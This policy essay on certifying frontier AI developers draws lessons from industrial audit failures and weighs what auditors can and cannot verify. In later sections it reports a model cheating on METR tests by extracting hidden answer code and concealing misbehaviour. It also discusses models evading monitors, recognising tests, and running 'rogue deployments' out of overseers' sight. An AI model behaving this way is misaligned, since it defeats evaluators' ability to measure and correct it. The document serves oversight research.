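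A 2020 law restricted self-certification of safety-critical systems and gave whistleblowers more protection. The FAA accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on changed products, an important issue in the case. Pressure on the certifier continued after the crashes. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure while the FAA was testing whether the repaired MAX could fly again.

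### Peer review in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, in addition to the inspections by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO examines how people run a plant more than how engineers designed it. About every two years it sends a team that includes staff from other utilities to watch the operators at work, interview them and grade the plant from 1 to 5.

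INPO issues no public certificate and keeps its grades confidential. It relies on peer pressure, with chief executives learning at an annual meeting how their plants compare with the rest. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the company's board, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO seems to have had most influence once the regulator had made the problem impossible to ignore.

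Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires its members to join INPO and considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums. Because the insurer would have to pay for a damaged reactor, it has more reason to check that the grades are accurate than a customer who merely likes to see a certificate.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by about 2000. Regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO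 nor the NRC had noticed the damage, although rust had been clogging filters in the building for years.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the closest precedent for a scheme in which AI developers reassure one another. Each utility knew that an accident at any plant could close every plant, so it wanted to know how the others behaved, and it could accept a scheme that told the public very little. However, most of the utilities that founded INPO were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing when a visitor learned how they ran a control room. AI developers compete with one another, and an engineer from one who spent two weeks inside another would learn things worth a great deal of money.

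A shared reputation also does not guarantee that rivals will police each other. Brundage and colleagues describe the 2008 scandal in which a Chinese manufacturer sold baby formula contaminated with the industrial chemical melamine. Thousands of babies went to hospital, and many Chinese parents still prefer foreign milk. Competing dairies had good reason to want the manufacturer stopped, but unlike the utilities, they had no common inspectorate with an incentive to investigate it.

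### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. A British government review later found that PIP implants ruptured at least twice as often as other brands.

European law required implants to carry the CE mark, and PIP needed an outside assessor to approve its design file and quality system. It hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance, so employees could hide the industrial silicone. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

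French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration had already inspected the production of a different kind of implant at the same factory and sent PIP a public warning letter about manufacturing faults.

In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that assessors such as TÜV Rheinland had to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records only if they had evidence that a product might not comply. An auditor could therefore do what the law required and learn almost nothing about the implants. The European Union has since made unannounced visits compulsory. The PIP case shows that combining a manufacturer's own declaration with outside assessment achieves little when the assessor depends on the manufacturer's documents. Brundage and colleagues cite the CE system as evidence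 that the two can work together, and they may be right for many ordinary products.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Testing the product would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen cheating on diesel emissions. Before a manufacturer could sell a diesel car in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to certify that the car's exhaust met the legal limits. The test ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from clues such as the steering wheel's position and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

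Outside researchers discovered this, not the certifiers. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars sold in America were clean. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with measuring equipment in the boot. A Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Passat's were 5 to 20 times the limit.

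California's air regulator then ran its own tests. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for the following year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

In hindsight, regulators had reason to look earlier. In 1998 several truck engine makers settled with the US government over software that kept emissions within the limits during the test but not on the motorway. In 2011 the European Commission's own scientists reported that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. That gap could have been innocent, since a laboratory test never matches real driving exactly. The American researchers' results were harder to explain away because a BMW they drove with the same measuring equipment mostly stayed within the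 limit. Since 2017 new car types in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads.

### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because the cladding was made of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report of September 2024, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation.

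Arconic supplied the panels either flat, for riveting to a wall, or folded into boxes called cassettes. Most of the panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes. Tests from 2005 onwards had shown Arconic that cassettes burned much worse than flat panels, but it withheld those results from the British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies construction products. In 2008 the Board issued a certificate that gave the panel a favourable fire rating without distinguishing between the two forms.

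The insulation manufacturers misled the market in other ways. Celotex passed a large fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then left the boards out of its description of the wall. Kingspan kept citing a 2005 test of an older version of its product. It also presented a test of one complete wall as if it supported using the insulation in many other wall designs.

The inquiry treated the certifiers as partly at fault as well as victims. It found that the Board had been too willing to accommodate its customers and had failed to insist on information it needed. The national accreditation body depended too much on the certifiers' candour. Architects and builders then relied on the certificates without asking what they were based on.

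The inquiry recommended that every certificate include all the test results that support it, and that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history. A list of passed tests means little if nobody knows how many the product failed. The inquiry also recommended that a single construction regulator issue the certificates. The government agreed to create the regulator but declined to let it certify products, arguing that doing so would give the regulator a new conflict of interest.

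### Do outside checks make anyone safer?

We can learn little from case histories about how often checks work, because nobody investigates a disaster that a certificate prevented. The best evidence comes from workplace safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that state safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar workplaces that they had not chosen.

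Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected group relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, damaged credit ratings or drove firms out of business.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was less of an experiment than its title suggests. Inspectors chose workplaces at random, but the researchers could not see the list the inspectors chose from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. In a Department of Labor review of the same title, the reviewers therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate". They were reassured that injuries in both groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

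The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that among 13,251 sites, those OSHA selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. At the sites inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4%, or about 0.8 injuries per inspection.

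These results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The estimate may be too low, because OSHA inspected about a quarter of the comparison sites within the following three years. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so if the effect is real, OSHA paid roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

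In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the difference comes from the longer period, and part probably from how they handled comparison sites that OSHA inspected later. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, which is encouraging for an auditor who can guess where harm is likely but not how much an audit would help.

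The evidence for certifiers whom companies invite in is thinner than for government inspectors who can impose fines. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a voluntary workplace safety standard that required companies to have certain procedures but did not set a maximum number of injuries. BSI, a British standards body, reports that the study found about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses at some 300 certified workplaces, and calls this conclusive proof. That is too strong, because BSI sells such certificates and companies that seek one may already care more about safety than those that don't. Still, the result counts against the view that certificates for procedures are always meaningless.

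If these studies are right, an inspection reduces injuries by between 3% and 9%. That is worth $3,400 a visit, but it would not reassure anyone worried about a single catastrophe. The studies also needed hundreds or thousands of workplaces and an outcome that happens often. With only a handful of frontier developers, no trial could show that audits prevent disasters. A scheme could measure a smaller effect. For example, it could randomly choose which of Northmoor's safeguards the auditors retest each month, then compare how often the retested safeguards and the others fail in use.

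### Warning signs and the limits of the comparison

In all of these cases, somebody had information that pointed to the problem before the problem became public, and often the certifier could have asked for that information.

| Case | What failed | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's employees did not pass on what they knew about MCAS, and the FAA treated a new function as a minor change | Delegated checkers report pressure, and inspections find mostly paperwork errors | Oblige delegates to report safety findings to the regulator, and examine any change that affects safety as if it were new |
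| Davis-Besse reactor | Two sets of inspectors missed severe corrosion | Staff keep clearing up a recurring fault without finding its cause | Follow up unexplained faults between scheduled reviews |
| PIP implants | The assessor checked documents and never tested the implants | Every visit is announced, and another regulator has found faults | Make surprise visits, test samples and compare purchases with sales |
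| Volkswagen diesels | Software recognised the test | Results in use are much worse than results in the laboratory | Measure in ordinary use and vary the test |
| Grenfell cladding | Arconic withheld bad results, and the certificate covered a form of the panel that burned far worse | A certificate covers more than the tests behind it | Publish the full test history and name the exact version and use |

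Most of these remedies would work for AI with little change. A certifier could name the exact version of Tarn that it tested, ask for failed tests as well as passed ones, and compare Northmoor's bills for computing power with the training runs Northmoor declared. But the older industries had advantages that an AI scheme lacks.

A type certificate covers a design that stays the same until the regulator approves a change, and the FAA had years to examine the MAX. Northmoor, by contrast, might retrain Tarn or rewrite its instructions several times in one month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automated monitoring of the model itself. Northmoor's auditor would also need to know about each change soon after it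 happened.

AI also has no accepted failure statistics. Aviation engineers aim to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can draw on decades of records for similar parts. Even their calculations can rest on a bad assumption, such as Boeing's about how fast pilots would react. For AI, an auditor has little more than the test results. If Tarn passes n independent tests in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 passes, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If customers sent Tarn 100 million similar requests a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what customers ask, which is often doubtful.

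Finally, an AI model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, but engineers had written the software on purpose, investigators could find the code, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model might pick up such behaviour in training without anyone at Northmoor intending or knowing it. The threat of punishment would then do little to prevent it, and staff could truthfully tell an auditor that they had never cheated. Measuring the model in ordinary use would still help, as it did with the cars, unless the model could also tell when auditors were watching there.

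## Choosing which properties of an AI system or developer to certify

A certificate has to name a property, and auditors can get much better evidence about some properties than others. An auditor can add up the hours that a developer's chips spent training models, but has no instrument for measuring how closely an AI system's goals match the ones its developer intended.

The table ranks seven candidate properties by strength of evidence, strongest first. In the first row, a "pass" means the test confirmed that the model has the dangerous capability. That result is bad for the developer but useful to a scheme that requires extra safeguards for such models. Model weights, in the fourth row, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

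| Property | Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence of a dangerous capability | Set the model the task in a safe environment and check how it succeeded | The model can do at least this much | How much more it can do |
| 2. Use of computing hardware | Compare chip inventories, usage logs and bills with declared training runs | The declared runs account for the hardware the auditor knows about | Hidden hardware, and how dangerous the resulting models are |
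| 3. Adherence to a stated process | Pick past decisions at random, read the records and interview the people involved | The company mostly did what it had promised | Whether the promises were good enough |
| 4. Security of model weights | Trace who can copy the weights, and hire experts to try to steal them | These experts failed with the time and tools they had | Whether a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service would succeed |
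| 5. Absence of a dangerous capability | Have skilled testers try to get the model to do the task | These testers failed | Whether better tools, more time or further training would change the result |
| 6. Strength of safeguards | Have testers seek forbidden help while the safeguards are on | The safeguards withstood these attempts | Attempts nobody has thought of, and the next version of the model |
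| 7. Alignment (whether the model pursues the intended goals) | Look for deception and rule-breaking in tests and in ordinary use | Nobody saw serious misbehaviour | Behaviour in situations nobody tested or watched |

The order of the rows is a judgement, and neighbouring rows are close. Weight security ranks above the absence of a capability because engineers designed the security measures, so an auditor can study their design as well as try to break them. Nobody designed Tarn's abilities one by one, so an auditor checking that a capability is absent has no such design to study.

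### What a company's records can support

Chips are expensive and use a lot of electricity, so suppliers and power companies have records that an auditor can compare with the developer's. Brundage and colleagues write that a company that cannot account for its computing may not fully understand its own activities, or may be misleading the auditors. The check works only for hardware that the auditor knows about. Finding secret training runs is a harder problem, and it matters most between states.

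A recent investigation shows both the value and the limits of such records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, including data on computing, between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called that figure very uncertain. A certificate that Anthropic's computing power had grown no faster than before could therefore have been accurate, yet it would have misled rivals who used it to judge whether Anthropic was slowing down.

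Auditors can also easily check adherence to a process by sampling. Suppose Northmoor promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before its employees start using it, but skips the tests for one model in ten. An auditor who checks 20 models at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.9²⁰). Few technical properties of a model can be checked as clearly with 20 observations.

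But the promise has to be precise. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

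METR's best estimate of the speed-up was about 2 times, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Whether it had may depend on whether one counts the whole speed-up or only the part caused by AI. If AI caused 80% of a twofold speed-up, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.8 times, slightly short of the line. No auditor could certify from that evidence whether Anthropic had complied. A standard can avoid this problem by attaching duties to events with clear dates, such as the start of a training run above a given size.

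Weight security is harder to sample, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The auditor can count the people who can copy the weights, check whether a large transfer sets off an alarm, and hire attackers to test the defenses. The company has clearly failed if the attackers get in, but a failed attack shows only that those attackers couldn't get in during the test. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken secrets related to AI research from at least two frontier developers, and they consider it likely that many similar thefts have never become public. The absence of known thefts is therefore weak evidence of good security.

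### Why presence is easier to show than absence

An auditor can show that Tarn is able to break into a well-defended network by finding one way of using it that works, but to show that it can't, the auditor has to rule out every way of using it, including ways that nobody has invented yet. If Tarn fails during the audit, it could still succeed later if customers give it better tools, let it run for longer or train it further.

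A reassuring test result can quickly become outdated. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. AISI stressed that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities.

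Twelve attempts were enough to show that the capability was present. If a model had failed all 12, an auditor could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 22%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, ten tries would cost only about $1,680. The calculation assumes that the attacker uses the model exactly as the testers did.

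Even showing that a model has a capability takes care, because the model can appear to complete a task by exploiting a fault in the test. Someone therefore has to check how it succeeded. A failure can also be misleading, for example if a mistake in the instructions made the task impossible.

Claims of absence still have some value when a model fails by a wide margin. If Tarn cannot break into a poorly defended network even with expert help, it is unlikely to break into a well-defended one next week. In its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used capability trends to set an upper limit on risks from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, and stated that the limit held only if the trend did not break. A year later, METR dated a doubling in Anthropic's pace to about October 2025, just before that assessment. This does not refute the forecast for OpenAI,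 a different company, but it shows that trends can break, which is why a certificate of absence should expire soon.

### How much a run of clean tests proves

Sometimes a developer wants to certify that failures are very rare. The 3/n rule, which gives the highest failure rate still plausible after n clean tests, comes from a short calculation. If Tarn's true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

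p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is an upper bound at 95% confidence, and the true rate could be zero. But if customers use Tarn a million times a day, the evidence is compatible with 1,000 failures a day. The auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

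The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 100 requests and reworded each 30 times, Tarn's success on one wording probably predicts its success on the others. In the worst case, the auditor has only 100 independent tests, and the bound on Tarn's failure rate rises to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose 1% of customers' requests are of a kind the auditor never thought to test. Tarn could fail on all of them, adding 10,000 failures a day, and still pass all 3,000 tests. More tests of the same sort would not reveal these failures.

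Aviation engineers faced the first of these problems decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

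Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut in which engineers fix each fault they find, record how much the failure rate falls, and project the trend forward. In one experimental program, removing faults reduced failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. At that rate of improvement, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

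AI developers can test their systems faster than makers of flight software can, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and many requests take only seconds. Butler and Finelli accept that tests can establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. But they add that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. With AI, a person may need an hour to decide whether one long answer would have helped a criminal. Long tasks are also expensive. At the median time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's network, 3,000 tests would take 45,000 hours of running time and cost about $500,000.

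For these reasons, a scheme should not rely on tests alone to certify failure rates as low as those of aircraft. It can certify a less strict rate for a well-defined use, such as summarising medical letters, if the auditor draws the test cases from real letters.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's "time horizon". METR gives models software tasks and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

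1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of four hours fails more often than it succeeds on tasks that take people a full working day.

To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR estimated h at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

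In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a second problem had joined the shortage of hard tasks. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
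|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. If a standard had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under the first scoring rule but not under the other two. Whoever wrote the scoring rule would have determined whether the model needed the safeguards, perhaps without realizing it.

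METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion was reasonable, but it relied on OpenAI's evidence more than an outsider might assume from hearing that METR had tested the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR revised its tasks in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's employees found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical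 arguments.

Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but a program cannot mark them, so METR has to rely on people's opinions, which are slow to collect and may differ. Longer tasks are hard to time because few people will spend weeks on one for METR. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about human times. Systematic errors as large as the normal differences between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A standard could therefore make better use of METR's data to decide how often to repeat an audit than to set a precise limit in hours.

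Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, by METR's own account, a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. For comparison, OpenAI estimated in October 2026 that its agents completed 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

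Naam's argument matters for certifying whether AI can replace researchers. It is less reassuring about hacking, because criminals can choose tasks that suit the model, and an intruder usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. A model's average performance across all the messy work in an office could therefore understate the danger of hacking.

### Safeguards and alignment

Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block dangerous answers, and monitors that track the model's actions. Testers can record how long they need to get past them, which is more informative than recording only that the system passed. If experts needed 200 hours to get forbidden help from Tarn last year and need 10 this year, the safeguards have become weaker relative to what attackers know.

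The result applies to only one version of the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's 2026 system card for the two models. OpenAI had found that they were worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and adjusted what they would refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. So a monitor that Northmoor never changed could become less effective because Tarn had improved. Auditors need to test safeguards again with each new model, even if the developer's description of them stays the same.

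Evidence about alignment is weaker still, because a model may behave well for more than one reason. In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because the faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. But METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

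A clean audit may prove little. Suppose, in an invented example, that an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model Tarn has dangerous goals, and that a well-behaved model would look clean in 95% of audits. If a dangerous model would look clean in only 20%, a clean audit reduces the suspicion to about 2%. If a dangerous model would look clean in 90%, the suspicion falls only to 9.5%. Nobody knows how well a dangerous model could hide its goals, so the auditor can't tell how much a clean audit should reduce the suspicion.

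Evaluation awareness makes this worse, and the system card that thezvi quotes reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same and changed only the supposed user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the supposed user worked for an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not help people anticipate new problems.

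Both are probably right. Samples from ordinary use would reveal common faults that tests miss, but they would provide little evidence about a fault that appears only in a crisis that hasn't yet happened. METR says that developers have to make sure models aren't learning to evade the monitors, and that the usual tests before release cannot establish this without deep access to a company's internal systems. At present a certifier can truthfully report which kinds of misbehaviour it looked for and what it found, but nobody knows enough to certify that Tarn "is aligned".

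### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Suppose auditors had solved all of these problems for one version of Tarn. They could still draw the wrong conclusion about Northmoor. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning that someone examines part of a company, or a simplified version of it, and treats the result as if it covered the whole. They describe four kinds:

- "Portfolio blindness" occurs when auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system. The public version of Tarn may be well controlled while Northmoor's own researchers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions.
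- "Configuration drift" occurs when the system around a model changes. Northmoor could leave Tarn's weights untouched but connect it to customers' email or relax a filter, and the audited system would no longer be the one in use.
- "Non-compositional safety and security" means that safe components can form an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software links many of its actions together over several hours.
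- "Boundary mismatch" occurs when a company protects its product better than its secrets. If Northmoor guards Tarn's website carefully but stores the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can run Tarn without any of the website's safeguards.

Safe components can add up to a risk. Suppose an AI system acts safely in 99.9% of its steps, and the steps are independent. Over a job of 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of doing something unsafe at least once. An auditor who tested single steps might call the system very reliable, while one who tested whole jobs would see it fail in most of them. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk because, as Brundage and colleagues note, strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model itself has worrying tendencies.

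### Certifying models or organisations

Brundage and colleagues conclude from these errors that auditors should focus on the company. They want auditors to combine evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, meaning how it makes decisions and who is responsible for them. Evidence about governance also helps an auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a test report deserves less trust if its author would have lost a bonus for delaying the release.

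METR has moved in the same direction, announcing in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity" instead of for a single model. By June 2026 it had published its first such assessment, using access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One conclusion, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. A certificate for a public chatbot would not cover those agents.

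Rival developers have a further reason to prefer certificates for companies, because they worry most about each other's unreleased models. Eastlake can already buy access to Tarn and test it, but it cannot test a model that Northmoor hasn't announced.

A certificate for a single model is still useful to a customer. A hospital that uses Tarn to summarise letters needs to know how well that version summarises them, and it can't learn this from knowing that Northmoor is well managed. Certifying a model is also quicker than certifying a developer, and it is easier to say exactly when the certificate stops applying.

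The main objection to certifying organisations is that it tends to certify paperwork. Northmoor could write excellent procedures, follow them all and still release a dangerous model, much as Boeing followed the established process with the 737 MAX. Companies are good at producing documents, and auditors under time pressure may just count them. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

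The objection is a good reason to distrust certificates that cover only documents. It is weaker against a scheme that makes auditors check each document against evidence the company could not easily have created for the audit. If Northmoor's policy requires a test before release, the auditor can rerun the test. If the minutes record that nobody objected to a launch, the auditor can ask the engineers in private. The evidence on workplace safety certificates also suggests that procedures are sometimes worth certifying, though nobody has shown this for AI.

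A scheme meant to reassure rivals could therefore certify the company and attach separate findings about particular models. In the public certificate, auditors might state that they had accounted for 98% of Northmoor's chip-hours over the past year. They might add that they had found the required safety tests for all of 29 randomly chosen model versions, which gives 95% confidence that Northmoor skipped the tests for fewer than one version in ten. They would also have to explain the missing 2% of chip-hours, because at a very large developer even that could be enough to train an undeclared model. Findings about what Tarn can do would go to the regulator, with the version, the date and the effort the testers made.

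## Setting the standard, the level of assurance and the expiry date

A certificate means little if the standard behind it is weak. An auditor could truthfully report that Northmoor had run the required safety tests on all 29 sampled versions of its models, even if the standard required only one ten-minute test. The same result also deserves more trust if auditors spent six months examining the company's records than if they spent two weeks typing questions into the model, and it deserves less trust once Northmoor has changed the model.

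Developers have begun to promise outside audits before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators still have no uniform set of rules. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

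### Where standards come from

Most frontier developers have a safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Each policy closely fits its company's work, and the company can fail to meet it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, which may have been sensible, but no outsider had to approve the change.

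A single company cannot easily change an international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls or justify leaving them out, audit itself and correct faults. A certifier can refuse to certify a company that has skipped one of these steps. But the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, and the company decides how much risk it will accept. A firm that recommends films and a firm that trains frontier models can hold the same certificate. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly checks.

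The European Union is also having "harmonised" standards written for its AI Act. Once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. These standards mainly concern high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier models as such. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. They released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025, but by the end of that year the Commission had cited none of the standards. A certifier should check that a standard has been cited in the Official Journal before relying on it, because a draft has no legal effect.

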